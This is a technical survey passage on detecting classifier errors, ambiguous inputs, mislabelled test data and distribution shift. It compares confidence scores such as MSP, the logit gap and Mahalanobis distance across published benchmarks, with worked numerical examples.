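Multiplying this ratio by accuracy / (1 − accuracy) gives the odds that the prediction is correct. Ranking by the ratio is therefore the same as ranking by the probability of error, an order that Franc and colleagues had already proved optimal. Heng and Soh show that the logit gap also gives this order if MSP equals the probability of being correct and the classes below the top two have almost no probability.

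If these conditions fail, there are other ways to estimate the ratio. Heng and Soh compare an input's distance to correctly classified training examples with its distance to misclassified ones, then add the logit gap or MSP to the result. They tested this on EVA (a network trained on ImageNet), CLIP (which matches photographs to written class names) and a text classifier for Amazon reviews. The table gives normalised AURC, where lower is better. The EVA column averages four test sets, three of which mix ordinary and shifted images.

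| Score | EVA | CLIP, ordinary ImageNet | Amazon reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.264 | 0.542 | 0.368 |
| Logit gap | 0.172 | 0.246 | 0.376 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.284 | 0.699 | 0.739 |
| Best combination | 0.157 | 0.187 | 0.354 |

The logit gap alone gives 86% of the improvement on EVA and 83% on CLIP, with no extra computation. On the reviews, it was slightly worse than MSP, and even the best combination gained little. The last row somewhat overstates the improvement, because a different combination was chosen for each column after the test. For CLIP, the score Heng and Soh call MSP is a closely related softmax score, so EVA gives the more direct comparison.

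These results conflict with Shin and Kim's less than the size of the gains suggests. In both studies, the ordinary Mahalanobis distance did worse than MSP, but distances helped when combined with a score computed from the logits. The main difference is that Heng and Soh included the logit gap, which improved on MSP far more than the distances improved on the logit gap.

The distances also need labelled data. On ImageNet with CLIP, the nearest-neighbour combination had a normalised AURC of 0.187 with all the labelled training images and 0.229 with 1% of them. With 0.1%, about one image per class, it scored 0.245, no better than the logit gap alone. The Mahalanobis combination needed more data. With 1% of the images, it scored 0.638, worse than MSP.

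Training can improve error detection even when MSP remains the score. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection*, studied networks that recognise human actions from video and optical flow, which records how each part of the picture moves. On four datasets, MSP was the best or nearly the best of the scores computed from an ordinary network's outputs. Its AUROC on the HMDB51 dataset was 0.883, against 0.857 for the maximum logit.

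Liu and colleagues noticed that the combined prediction was often less confident than the prediction from video or motion alone, and that this happened more often when the combined prediction was wrong. They therefore added a training penalty for each such drop:

½ [max(0, c₁ − c) + max(0, c₂ − c)]

c is the MSP of the combined prediction, and c₁ and c₂ are the MSPs from the two separate sources. The network can reduce the penalty by combining its sources better or by lowering the confidence of predictions from an unreliable one. Training also included artificial examples with some video and motion features swapped. AUROC rose by up to 1.6 percentage points over the best earlier method. The final confidence score was still MSP, so this result supports changing the training rather than replacing the score.

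### When the extra cost pays

The logit gap and the normalised logit come first because they use outputs the network has already computed. Storing training features or running more networks makes sense only if these two scores fail to improve a poor ranking. CANARY requires fairly little storage and computing time once a user has the training data. For ViT-B/16, it needs about 0.6 GB of storage and adds 50 microseconds to a single prediction on a consumer graphics card. Even a small gain can justify these requirements, especially for a classifier that handles millions of inputs.

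An ensemble takes several times as much compute to train and run, but its higher accuracy can prevent more undetected errors than a better ranking would. The network for abdominal scans has an accuracy of 90.2%. If its AUROC is assumed to be 0.85, the AUGRC formula implies that raising AUROC by 0.009 would avoid about 8 undetected errors per 10,000 inputs, averaged over all coverages. Raising accuracy to 92.1%, as the ensemble did, would avoid about 40 even if AUROC stayed the same. The ensemble is therefore a reasonable choice when errors have serious consequences and predictions don't have to be fast.

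Repeating the prediction on altered copies of an input is harder to justify. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* tested a score based on whether a prediction stays the same after slight rotation, blur, noise and other changes. On undistorted images, the score's AUROC was 0.057 lower than MSP's for convolutional networks with features fixed before training on the task, and it needed 8 to 15 times as much computation.

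The gap between the top two logits explains most of this result. If the gap is 5, an alteration can change the predicted class only by raising another logit by at least 5 relative to the top one. The original output already gives the gap, so altered copies add only the size of the shift in the logits. Among images with similar gaps, the size of the shift predicted errors with an AUROC of just 0.515.

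The extra computation helped when something had corrupted the confidence. The consistency score distinguished clean images from those with small changes designed to fool the network, with an AUROC of 0.83, against 0.37 for MSP. It also beat the logit gap on noisy images, but not on kinds of shift absent from the data used to fit the detector. An attacker who knew about the check could evade it, though far fewer of the attacks then succeeded.

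Before adopting a new score, a user should compare it with the existing one at the coverage the system will use. *From Failure Prediction to Component Selection in Semantic Segmentation* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied networks that divide street scenes into regions such as road and pavement. In one comparison, a new score raised AUROC from 0.838 to 0.842, but at 90% coverage it also raised the share of kept regions that were wrong from 24.5% to 24.7%. The AUROC pooled all regions, while the error rate gave each image equal weight, so a higher AUROC did not guarantee a lower error rate.

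## Detecting ambiguous inputs

Error detection counts a prediction as correct if it matches the input's label, but for an ambiguous input that match is partly luck. Suppose 60% of informed people would call a blurred photograph a cat and 40% would call it a dog. A network that answers "cat" has given the best available answer, but whether it counts as correct depends on who labelled the photograph. A detector of ambiguous inputs should flag the photograph whatever its label, while an error detector should flag it only if the label is "dog", which cannot be determined from the photograph.

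*Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella, 2022) defines an input as truly ambiguous if more than one class has a probability above zero. Ambiguity therefore depends on the input and the task, regardless of what a particular network outputs. The definition excludes wrong labels, where the labelled class has zero probability, and inputs that belong to no class.

### The highest possible AUROC

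Ambiguity limits AUROC even for a classifier that outputs the exact posterior for every input. For example, in a set of 1,000 inputs, half might have a largest posterior of 0.99 and the other half 0.60.

| Largest posterior | Inputs | Correct predictions | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 500 | 495 | 5 |
| 0.60 | 500 | 300 | 200 |

The 205 errors and 795 correct predictions form 162,975 pairs. MSP orders 200 × 495 = 99,000 of them correctly and ties on 5 × 495 + 200 × 300 = 62,475. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 0.80. No other score can be expected to do better, because errors occur at random within each half. MSP also separates the ambiguous half from the clear half perfectly, so its AUROC for detecting ambiguity is 1.

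A low AUROC therefore does not always mean that the score is bad. The AUROC ceiling depends on how many inputs are ambiguous and how evenly their posteriors are split. In the table below, every unambiguous input has a largest posterior of 0.99.

| Share of ambiguous inputs | Their largest posterior | Error rate | Highest possible AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.60 | 4.9% | 0.88 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 20.5% | 0.80 |
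| 50% | 0.90 | 5.5% | 0.72 |
| 100% | 0.60 | 40% | 0.50 |

Milder ambiguity can lower the highest achievable AUROC. When the largest posterior is 0.90, the ambiguous half contains 450 correct predictions and 50 errors that no score can separate. An AUROC of 0.72 would be the best possible result on that dataset but a poor one on the dataset in the first row.

Ambiguity also limits how far rejection can reduce selective risk. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare a real system with an ideal one that keeps all its correct predictions before any error. They bound the gap in accuracy at a given coverage by the sum of three terms:

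- Bayes noise, the error rate that the best possible classifier would have on the kept inputs
- approximation error, from the network's departures from that classifier
- ranking error, from keeping the wrong inputs

In the example with 1,000 inputs, the ideal system would keep 795 predictions without a mistake. A system given the posteriors would keep the 500 clear inputs and 295 ambiguous ones, with 5 + 118 = 123 expected errors, a selective risk of 15.5%. The whole gap is Bayes noise, so a better ranking can't reduce it. Rabanser and Papernot suggest collecting repeated labels to reduce this noise. That helps when the cause is careless labelling, but a photograph too blurred to show whether the animal is a cat or a dog stays ambiguous however many people label it.

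### Single labels and human votes

Standard training gives each photograph a target of 1 for its labelled class and 0 for the others. If different people label many similar photographs and about 60% of the labels are "cat", a network can still learn that proportion. But a large network can also memorise the label of each training photograph, which pushes its confidence towards 1.

Majority votes remove the ambiguity from the labels. If 51 people vote on each photograph and each has a 60% chance of choosing "cat" over the alternative, "cat" wins about 93% of the time. A network that learned these labels perfectly would have an MSP of about 0.93 on such photographs instead of 0.60. *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) points out that majority labels are the ideal target only if every other class has zero probability.

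The CIFAR-10H dataset contains the full distribution of human answers for the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test photographs. Each of 2,571 online workers classified 200 photographs, with an obvious one every 20 trials to check their attention. This produced 511,400 judgments, about 51 per photograph. CIFAR-10 is useful for studying ambiguity because its photographs measure only 32 by 32 pixels, so people often disagree about them.

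Peterson and colleagues then trained eight network designs on these photographs, once with the human distributions as targets and once with single labels. They tested the networks on the 50,000 photographs of the usual training set. Training on the human distributions raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5%. It also made the networks much less confident when wrong and only slightly less confident when right. This should make errors easier to detect, although the comparison used average confidence, not AUROC.

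When networks are trained on a single label per image, their uncertainty only loosely tracks how much people disagree about the label. Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, fine-tuned eight image networks on CIFAR-10 and on FER+, a dataset in which up to ten people labeled each face with one of eight emotions. They measured human disagreement as the entropy of the votes, and its rank correlation with the networks' uncertainty was between 0.24 and 0.55.

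Singh and Pakrashi found that all eight networks chose the same class for 50.4% of the CIFAR-10 photographs while the human annotators were divided. This figure overstates the problem, because "divided" means only that the vote was not unanimous. If every photograph were perfectly clear and each annotator clicked the wrong class 2% of the time, all 51 votes would agree on only 36% of photographs, the same share they observed. Misclicks can't explain all the disagreement, since the second most common answers tended to be similar classes, such as dog for cat, but a single stray vote is weak evidence of ambiguity. The networks' agreement also doesn't show that they were confident, as all eight could have chosen the same class with a maximum softmax probability of 0.5.

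The results for faces are more informative because each face had at most ten votes and there was more real disagreement among voters. People were divided on 88% of the faces on which the networks disagreed, and on 59% of those on which the networks agreed. Disagreement between networks was therefore a fairly good sign that a face was ambiguous, but their agreement did not reliably indicate that it was clear.

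Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, found similarly loose correlations on ImageNet. For almost all of the 18 methods they tested there, the uncertainty estimates had a rank correlation between 0.37 and 0.46 with the entropy of several annotators' labels. A correlation of 1 is impossible because many photographs have equal label entropy, and the highest achievable value is unknown.

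### Images made to be ambiguous

Ordinary test sets contain few clearly ambiguous images, and low confidence on these sets usually has some other cause. Weiss and colleagues examined the 300 MNIST test images, out of 10,000, with the highest softmax entropy under a standard classifier, and judged only 18 to be possibly ambiguous. The rest were either not valid digits or clear digits that the network had failed to recognise.

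Researchers have therefore generated ambiguous images. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, built Ambiguous-MNIST with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images into a few numbers and reconstructs them. They blended the compressed forms of two digits, reconstructed an image from the blend and sampled its labels from the softmax probabilities of a group of digit classifiers. They used the same classifiers to discard junk images and to select images with a wide range of entropies. The dataset has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images.

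Weiss and colleagues object that this is circular as a test of softmax scores, because softmax scores helped to choose the images. They also found that 37% of the supposedly ambiguous images had unambiguous labels. Their own generator, AmbiGuess, uses no classifier of the kind under test:

1. Train a separate autoencoder for each pair of classes, such as 3 and 8, and force the two classes into well-separated clusters of compressed images.
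2. Pick points between the clusters, favouring regions where small movements change the image most.
3. Use a part of the autoencoder called the discriminator to estimate the probability of each class at that point.
4. Reconstruct the image and keep it for the test set only if the two probabilities differ by at most 0.25, which allows splits from 50/50 to 62.5/37.5.

To check the images, Weiss and colleagues trained networks on ordinary and ambiguous digits together. These networks classified 53% of the ambiguous test digits correctly, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two classes. For 95% of the images, the two classes they gave the highest probabilities were the intended pair. For networks trained only on ordinary digits, the top two classes matched the intended pair for 32% of the images, probably because the generated images differed from their training data as well as being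 ambiguous.

The main experiment tested 16 detectors on digits and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. In the table, AUROC is the chance that a detector rates an ambiguous or foreign image as more suspect than an ordinary test image. The foreign images are pictures of clothing for the digit classifiers and pictures of digits for the clothing classifiers.

| Score | Ambiguous digits | Ambiguous clothing | Foreign images, digit classifier | Foreign images, clothing classifier |
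|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Entropy | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Autoencoder reconstruction error | 0.62 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.49 |

MSP and entropy detected ambiguity very well, while the Mahalanobis distance was far better at detecting foreign images. Weiss and colleagues conclude that a system needs several detectors to cover every kind of difficult input.

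The 0.96 for MSP is probably higher than an ordinary classifier would reach, because all the tested networks had trained on similar ambiguous images. That training made the test images familiar to the networks, but few real training sets contain 20,000 deliberately ambiguous examples. Some of the images are also unrealistic, such as a cross between a shoe and a bag.

The distance scores are harder to interpret. By Mahalanobis distance, ambiguous images were more typical than ordinary ones in about two pairs out of three, compared with the half expected from a score unrelated to ambiguity (an AUROC of 0.5). This may be because generated images vary less than real ones and so lie closer to the average features.

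### Ambiguous or unfamiliar

The right response to low confidence depends on its cause. Weiss and colleagues give the example of a system that looks for cancer in ultrasound images. If confidence is low because the image shows an unfamiliar implant, a doctor can recognise it and the labelled image can improve later training. If the image doesn't contain enough information to decide, the patient needs a probability and perhaps another examination. If the image isn't an ultrasound at all, the system should not give an answer.

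A low maximum softmax probability (MSP) alone is not enough to tell whether an input is ambiguous or unlike the training data. For a classifier trained on cats and dogs, a photograph halfway between the two has aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from overlapping classes, while a photograph of a raccoon has epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in what the network has learned. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, explain that a softmax layer can learn intermediate probabilities where classes overlap, but has no built-in tendency to become less confident far from the training data.

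One proposal is to measure how much several networks disagree. If the classes really overlap, every well-trained network should give a split answer. On an unfamiliar input, each network may be confident in a different class. The entropy of the average prediction then divides into two parts:

entropy of the average = average entropy + mutual information

The average entropy is meant to measure aleatoric uncertainty. The mutual information, which is zero when all the networks give the same probabilities, is meant to measure epistemic uncertainty. With two networks and two classes, the calculation looks like this:

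| Cat probabilities from the two networks | MSP of the average | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.69 |

Monte Carlo dropout allows the same calculation with repeated runs of one network.

Mukhoti and colleagues propose a method that needs less computation and uses a single network. After training, they fit a normal distribution to the features of each class and use these distributions to estimate a new input's density, meaning how common its features are in the training data. The method treats low-density inputs as unfamiliar, whatever their softmax output. It treats the remaining inputs as ambiguous if their softmax entropy is high and clear if it is low.

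The experiments support using both softmax entropy and feature density. Softmax entropy separated ordinary digits from ambiguous ones, but on clothing images it could take almost any value. Feature density separated clothing from digits, but not ordinary digits from ambiguous ones. It also worked only if the network mapped different inputs to different features, and it failed with two older designs that mapped clothing to the same features as digits.

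Mukhoti and colleagues also tested the method on active learning, in which a program chooses which inputs people should label next. The pool contained 1,000 ordinary digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones. When the program picked the inputs with the highest softmax entropy, it selected ambiguous images, from which a network learns little, and accuracy never rose above about 50%. When it picked inputs with low feature density, accuracy reached 70% with 240 labels.

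Results on more realistic data are much less encouraging. In their benchmark, Jaeger and colleagues computed both parts of the entropy with Monte Carlo dropout. They expected average entropy to do better on ordinary test images and mutual information to do better on new classes. Average entropy generally did, but mutual information had no consistent advantage. When a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 also received images of house numbers, AURC multiplied by 1,000 (lower is better) was 453 with mutual information and 429 with average entropy. When the training data was CIFAR-100, mutual information did slightly better, at 535 against 544. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that the measures did not distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty in practice.

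Mucsányi and colleagues tested the separation more directly by measuring the rank correlation between the two parts on ImageNet. It was at least 0.78 for all twelve methods that produce both, which is too high for parts meant to measure different things. Some correlation is unavoidable, because ambiguous photographs are rare in the training data and therefore also somewhat unfamiliar, but Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this explains a correlation of at most 0.45. The separation also failed on the generated images of Weiss and colleagues. The mutual information of an ensemble should not rise with ambiguity in images like those the ensemble trained on, but it detected ambiguous digits with an AUROC of 0.84.

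The method of Mukhoti and colleagues also did poorly in the ImageNet benchmark, with the lowest AUROC of all the methods (0.675) for telling mildly corrupted photographs from clean ones. The Mahalanobis score did best, partly because it was tuned on corruptions of the same strength, and its advantage disappeared with stronger ones. But the score was almost uncorrelated with human disagreement, and its rank correlation with an ordinary network's uncertainty was only 0.15. Combining two scores built for different purposes therefore looks more promising than splitting one score into two.

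*Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a system that sends ambiguous faces to a person and rejects unfamiliar inputs. On FER+, the ensemble's aleatoric score had a rank correlation of 0.657 with annotator disagreement. Its epistemic score, which ideally would not respond to disagreement, still reached 0.586. A single score from a network trained on the full distribution of annotator votes reached 0.671. One score is therefore enough to find ambiguous faces, and the reason to add a second would be to detect inputs unlike the training faces.

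### Wrong labels in the test set

Wrong labels distort the test in a different way, because they can make correct predictions count as errors. The classifier is often confident in these predictions because the image is clear. In the CIFAR-10 comparison by Traub and colleagues, the most confident errors were on ambiguous or mislabelled photographs. Deep Gamblers made only four errors in roughly the most confident 27% of its predictions. If all four labels were wrong, it made no real errors in that range.

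The effect on AUROC is easy to estimate if wrong labels fall at random on images that the classifier gets right. These false errors then have the same distribution of MSPs as correct predictions, so each is ranked below a correct prediction only half the time. If a fraction f of the recorded errors are false and the AUROC for real errors is A, the measured value is

(1 − f) × A + f × 0.5.

Suppose a test set has 50 such labels and A is 0.95. A classifier with 1,000 real errors has a measured AUROC of 0.93. If a classifier has 100 real errors, a third of its recorded errors are false and its measured AUROC falls to 0.80. The more accurate classifier appears to rank its errors much worse, although both rank their real errors equally well.

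Annotators should recheck the labels on a random sample of the other predictions as well as on the classifier's confident errors, without seeing the classifier's answers. Checking only the confident errors would bias the test in the classifier's favour, because wrong labels can also make real errors look correct. A clear majority against the original label suggests that the label was wrong, while a divided vote suggests that the input is ambiguous.

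### Testing with several annotators

Three votes per input are too few to measure ambiguity. With a true split of 60/40, all three annotators agree 28% of the time, so many ambiguous inputs look clear. With ten votes, all ten agree less than 1% of the time. The annotators also need the relevant knowledge, or their disagreement will reflect their own uncertainty more than the input's ambiguity.

An evaluator can test how well a score detects ambiguity by computing its rank correlation with the entropy of the votes. Another option is to label an input ambiguous if, for example, its top class has less than 80% of the votes, and then compute an AUROC for separating ambiguous inputs from clear ones. A cut-off like this prevents a single stray vote from making an input count as ambiguous, but the evaluator should fix it in advance.

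The same votes can be used to evaluate error detection. If 60% of annotators agree with a prediction, the evaluator counts it as 0.6 of a correct prediction and 0.4 of an error. An AUROC computed with these weights doesn't depend on which annotator supplied the official label. Ranking the predictions by their share of the votes then estimates the highest AUROC any score could reach for that classifier. If MSP reaches 0.77 and this ceiling is 0.80, a better score could add only about 0.03. The evaluator should rank by half of each input's votes and weight by the other half, because using the same votes for both makes the ceiling look too high.

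The choice of labels also affects calibration. Suppose a network answers "cat" with an MSP of 0.99 for 100 photographs, each with a 60/40 vote in favour of cat. It is almost perfectly calibrated against the majority labels, but badly overconfident against individual annotators, who agree with it only 60% of the time. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) therefore uses the full distribution of labels as its standard. Its datasets include CIFAR-10H and ChaosNLI, a text dataset in which 100 people judged how one sentence relates to another and often disagreed. For skin images without public votes from individual doctors, the paper simulates annotators using known patterns of confusion between diagnoses. This is a weaker test, because simulated votes can't show which images doctors find ambiguous.

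*Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) uses the votes on each image to set the cost of misclassifying it, so an error costs more when the votes are nearly unanimous than when they are divided. Two classifiers with the same accuracy can therefore have different costs. This method suits applications in which any defensible answer is acceptable. When the votes on a medical scan split 60/40, however, a wrong answer may do serious harm, and Chow's rule is then more suitable.

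## When the data change after training

A threshold chosen on validation data can fail when the inputs change. There are two kinds of distribution shift, and they call for different responses. In the first, the classes stay the same but the inputs look different, for example because a hospital buys a new scanner or a road camera films in fog. The classifier can still be right about these inputs, so a good system keeps its correct predictions. In the second, the inputs belong to none of the classifier's classes, such as a letter given to a digit classifier. Every prediction for these inputs is wrong, so the system should reject them all.

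### Known classes that look different

Cattelan and Silva used ImageNet-C to measure the effect of changes in image appearance. The dataset contains ImageNet photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and fog, at five levels of severity. Their ResNet-50 classified 80.8% of the original photographs correctly. Averaged over the 15 corruptions, its accuracy fell to 67.8% at the first level, 58.9% at the second and 26.5% at the fifth.

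Rejection can restore the original accuracy, but it greatly reduces coverage. At the second level, a network using MSP has to cut its coverage from 100% to 52.3% to reach 80.8% accuracy. Of 10,000 photographs, it then keeps 5,231, including about 1,000 that it misclassified. It rejects about 3,110 errors and 1,660 correct predictions.

A perfect ranking would keep all 5,890 correct predictions and add errors until accuracy fell to 80.8%, which would give 73% coverage. Lower accuracy alone therefore accounts for 27 of the 48 percentage points of lost coverage. The other 21 are lost because MSP ranks some errors above correct predictions. Using the largest normalised logit instead recovers some of this loss, reaching 58.6% coverage at the second level, although Cattelan and Silva tuned it only on uncorrupted photographs.

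MSP also ranks errors imperfectly on ordinary photographs, so these figures don't show whether the shift made the ranking worse. To find out, Cattelan and Silva tested their 84 classifiers on ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected in the same way as the original test set. Normalised AURC got worse for every classifier, even with the best post-hoc score.

They attribute most of this decline to the fall in accuracy. On ordinary photographs, less accurate classifiers tend to rank their errors worse, and the same strong relationship held on ImageNetV2 and, for six of the classifiers, on ImageNet-C. A network that loses accuracy under shift ranks its errors about as well as its new accuracy would suggest. This evidence is a correlation, so shift could also damage the ranking separately. Rabanser and Papernot treat shift as a separate source of the gap between real and ideal systems. On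 either account, the remedy is a classifier that stays accurate on the changed inputs.

### Why a fixed threshold fails

The coverage of 52.3% is achievable only if someone has moved the threshold to the right place, which requires labels for the corrupted photographs. If the threshold stays where it was, selective risk can rise because errors become more common or because they become more confident. In the earlier example of a threshold that keeps 80% of correct predictions and 20% of errors, raising the error rate from 5% to 20% raised selective risk from 1.3% to 5.9%. If errors also become more confident, so that the same threshold keeps 40% of them, selective risk reaches 11.1%.

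A statistical guarantee does not prevent this, because it covers only new inputs that resemble the validation data. Zhou and Wang demonstrated the problem with six simulated groups of inputs that differed in error rates and scores. They set thresholds with the Clopper-Pearson limit, allowing a 10% chance of exceeding the target error rate. When all six groups appeared in both the validation and the test data, the error rate never exceeded the 10% target in 100 trials. When three groups supplied the validation data and the other three the test data, it did in 27. The formula was the same in both experiments, so the difference between the groups must have caused the failures.

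Zhou and Wang also tried computing a threshold for each validation group and using the strictest. This reduced failures to 1%, but coverage fell from 62% to 2%. A smaller δ, the accepted chance that the limit is too low, also adds some margin. Jaeger and colleagues applied selection with guaranteed risk to corrupted CIFAR-100 photographs and found that the guarantees with larger δ failed first. However, choosing the right margin requires knowing how large the shift will be.

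### Noticing a shift without labels

Labels for new inputs often arrive late or not at all, so a user needs warning signs that don't depend on them. Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022), in *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, use coverage. Their method works as follows:

1. Choose several target coverages and use unlabelled inputs from the original source to find a threshold for each.
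2. For each threshold, compute a lower limit that coverage should rarely fall below if the source stays the same.
3. Measure coverage on each new window of inputs and raise an alarm if it violates the limits systematically.

The size of the window determines how small a change the user can detect. If normal coverage is 85%, a window of 100 inputs will usually have coverage between 78% and 92%, and a window of 1,000 between 83% and 87%. In tests with three ImageNet networks, the method was more powerful overall and much faster than standard statistical comparisons of old and new inputs.

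Coverage alone can't show how harmful a shift is, because a more harmful shift can lower coverage by less. In the example above, coverage falls from 77% to 68% when errors become more common, but only to 72% when they also become more confident.

*Predicted Class Correction* (2026) shows the same problem on ImageNet-C. The system lists every class whose score passes a threshold set on uncorrupted photographs. If no class passes, the list is empty, which amounts to a rejection.

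| Corruption | Level | Empty lists | Other lists that contain the true class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 3 | 6% | 90% |
| Fog | 3 | 14% | 73% |
| Elastic distortion | 5 | 16% | 32% |
| Contrast | 5 | 76% | 22% |

The system rejects three quarters of the photographs when the contrast changes, which makes that change easy to notice. It rejects almost the same number under fog as under elastic distortion, which warps the image, but its remaining answers are far less reliable under elastic distortion.

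Another approach is to estimate the classifier's accuracy on the new data. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022), Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues choose a threshold so that the share of labelled validation inputs above it equals the classifier's accuracy on those inputs. For example, if that accuracy is 90% and 90% of the validation inputs have an MSP above 0.62, the threshold is 0.62. If 75% of new inputs are above it, the estimated accuracy on the new data is 75%. In their experiments, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

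The estimate is too high when a shift produces confident errors, because these errors also lie above the threshold. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) argues that confidence-based estimates also work less well when some classes are much rarer than others, as is common in medical images. No method that uses only the inputs can detect a change in what the labels mean, such as a new company policy on which emails count as spam.

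False alarms are also a problem, because many shifts do no harm. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) criticises existing monitors for lacking guarantees against them. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tests whether the model's risk has risen too far above its normal level, and limits the probability of a false alarm. An alarm from a simpler monitor is a reason to label a sample of recent inputs, but it doesn't prove that the classifier has got worse.

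### Confidence far from the training data

Inputs of no known class raise a more basic problem, which a classifier with a single measurement x can illustrate. Take the two normally distributed classes from the example of Chow's rule, with means of −1 and +1 and a standard deviation of 1. A linear classifier with logits x and −x then gives the exact posterior. The gap between its logits is 2x, so

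MSP = 1 / (1 + exp(−2|x|)).

| x | Logit gap | MSP |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.881 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.998 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.999999998 |

An input at x = 10 is nine standard deviations from the nearer mean, so it almost certainly belongs to neither class, yet its MSP is almost 1. The formula assumes that every input comes from one of the two classes. Under that assumption the probability is correct, because the class at +1 is overwhelmingly more likely.

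In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove that a large family of deep networks behaves the same way. A ReLU unit replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. A network of these units divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input.

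Now multiply an input x by a growing number α. Because there are finitely many regions and each is convex, the scaled input eventually enters one that it never leaves. There, the logit of class k is

zₖ = α(vₖ · x) + aₖ,

where vₖ and aₖ are constants for that region. The class with the largest vₖ · x wins once α is large enough, and its lead over every other class grows in proportion to α. The MSP therefore approaches 1. The only exceptions are rare ties, or regions in which two classes have identical vₖ. Temperature scaling doesn't help, since dividing the logits by a constant only slows the growth, and the MSP eventually passes any rejection threshold below 1.

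Hein and colleagues confirmed this by scaling up random noise until their networks reached 99.9% confidence. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a digit classifier and 8.1 for a CIFAR-10 network. Most of the scaled inputs had pixel values outside the permitted range, so they were not valid images, and the theorem does not apply directly to inputs with a fixed range. But when they forced the values back into that range, at least 98.7% of the images still had an MSP above 95%.

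They also trained networks to give every class equal probability on noise images, and on the nearby variants of those images where the network was most confident. For the CIFAR-10 network, this raised the AUROC for recognising house numbers as unfamiliar from 0.850 to 0.981, without increasing the test error. For CIFAR-100 photographs, which look much more like the training data, the AUROC barely changed, from 0.856 to 0.852.

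### Why unfamiliar images often get low confidence

The theorem does not describe typical unfamiliar images. If it did, MSP would be useless for detecting them, but Pearce and colleagues point out that softmax confidence reaches AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.99 on standard tests, and that methods designed for the task typically add only 0.01 to 0.05. Most of the AUROCs that Hendrycks and Gimpel reported in 2016 were also between 0.75 and 0.99.

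Pearce and colleagues give two reasons. One is that training spreads the classes out evenly in the last layer, which leaves a large region of low confidence between them. To test this, they fixed the last layer of a small digit classifier in various arrangements and trained the rest of the network. Accuracy was about 99.5% with every arrangement, but AUROCs for detecting images of clothing were high only with the even arrangement and the one learned in training.

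The other reason is that a deep network responds mainly to the features that distinguish its classes. An unfamiliar image rarely contains these features in the usual combinations, so the activations in the last layer tend to be weaker. This shrinks the gaps between the logits, much as a higher temperature does. If the activations for the animal photograph with logits 4, 2 and 1 were half as strong, the logits would be 2, 1 and 0.5 (ignoring constant terms), and the MSP would fall from 0.844 to 0.629.

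The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because they mean different things by "far". Hein and colleagues magnify an input without limit, while Pearce and colleagues study unfamiliar images with ordinary pixel values. A program can easily reject values outside the permitted range, so the results on ordinary images matter more in practice. In Pearce and colleagues' tests, MSP failed mainly because unfamiliar images produced the same last-layer features as known classes, and less because confidence grew far from the data. Networks pretrained on other images had less of this overlap. A threshold on MSP also gives little protection against inputs that people deliberately alter to cause confident errors.

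Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that any such score will make some errors. The prediction for a familiar input can be uncertain, as with an ambiguous photograph, and an unfamiliar input can closely resemble a known class. They find that larger models, more data, and scores that combine features with logits do not remove this mismatch.

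### Two goals in conflict

MSP becomes less useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs when many classes look alike. A network trained on dozens of dog breeds may clearly identify a dog but split its probability among several breeds, which gives a familiar input a low MSP. In *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) therefore proposed using the maximum logit instead, which outperformed earlier scores on all their large-scale tasks. Three invented inputs to a ten-class network show why it can help.

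| Input | Logits | MSP | Maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear photograph of a cat | 10, and nine of 0 | 1.00 | 10 |
| Dog of uncertain breed | 10, 9.8, and eight of 0 | 0.55 | 10 |
| Unfamiliar object | 3, and nine of 0 | 0.69 | 3 |

MSP ranks the unfamiliar object above the dog, while the maximum logit ranks it last. But the maximum logit also gives the dog the same score as the cat, although the network could easily have the dog's breed wrong. Switching from MSP to the maximum logit therefore helps to detect unfamiliar inputs but makes a likely error harder to detect. This fits the FD-Shifts and CANARY comparisons, in which the maximum logit was usually worse than MSP at detecting errors.

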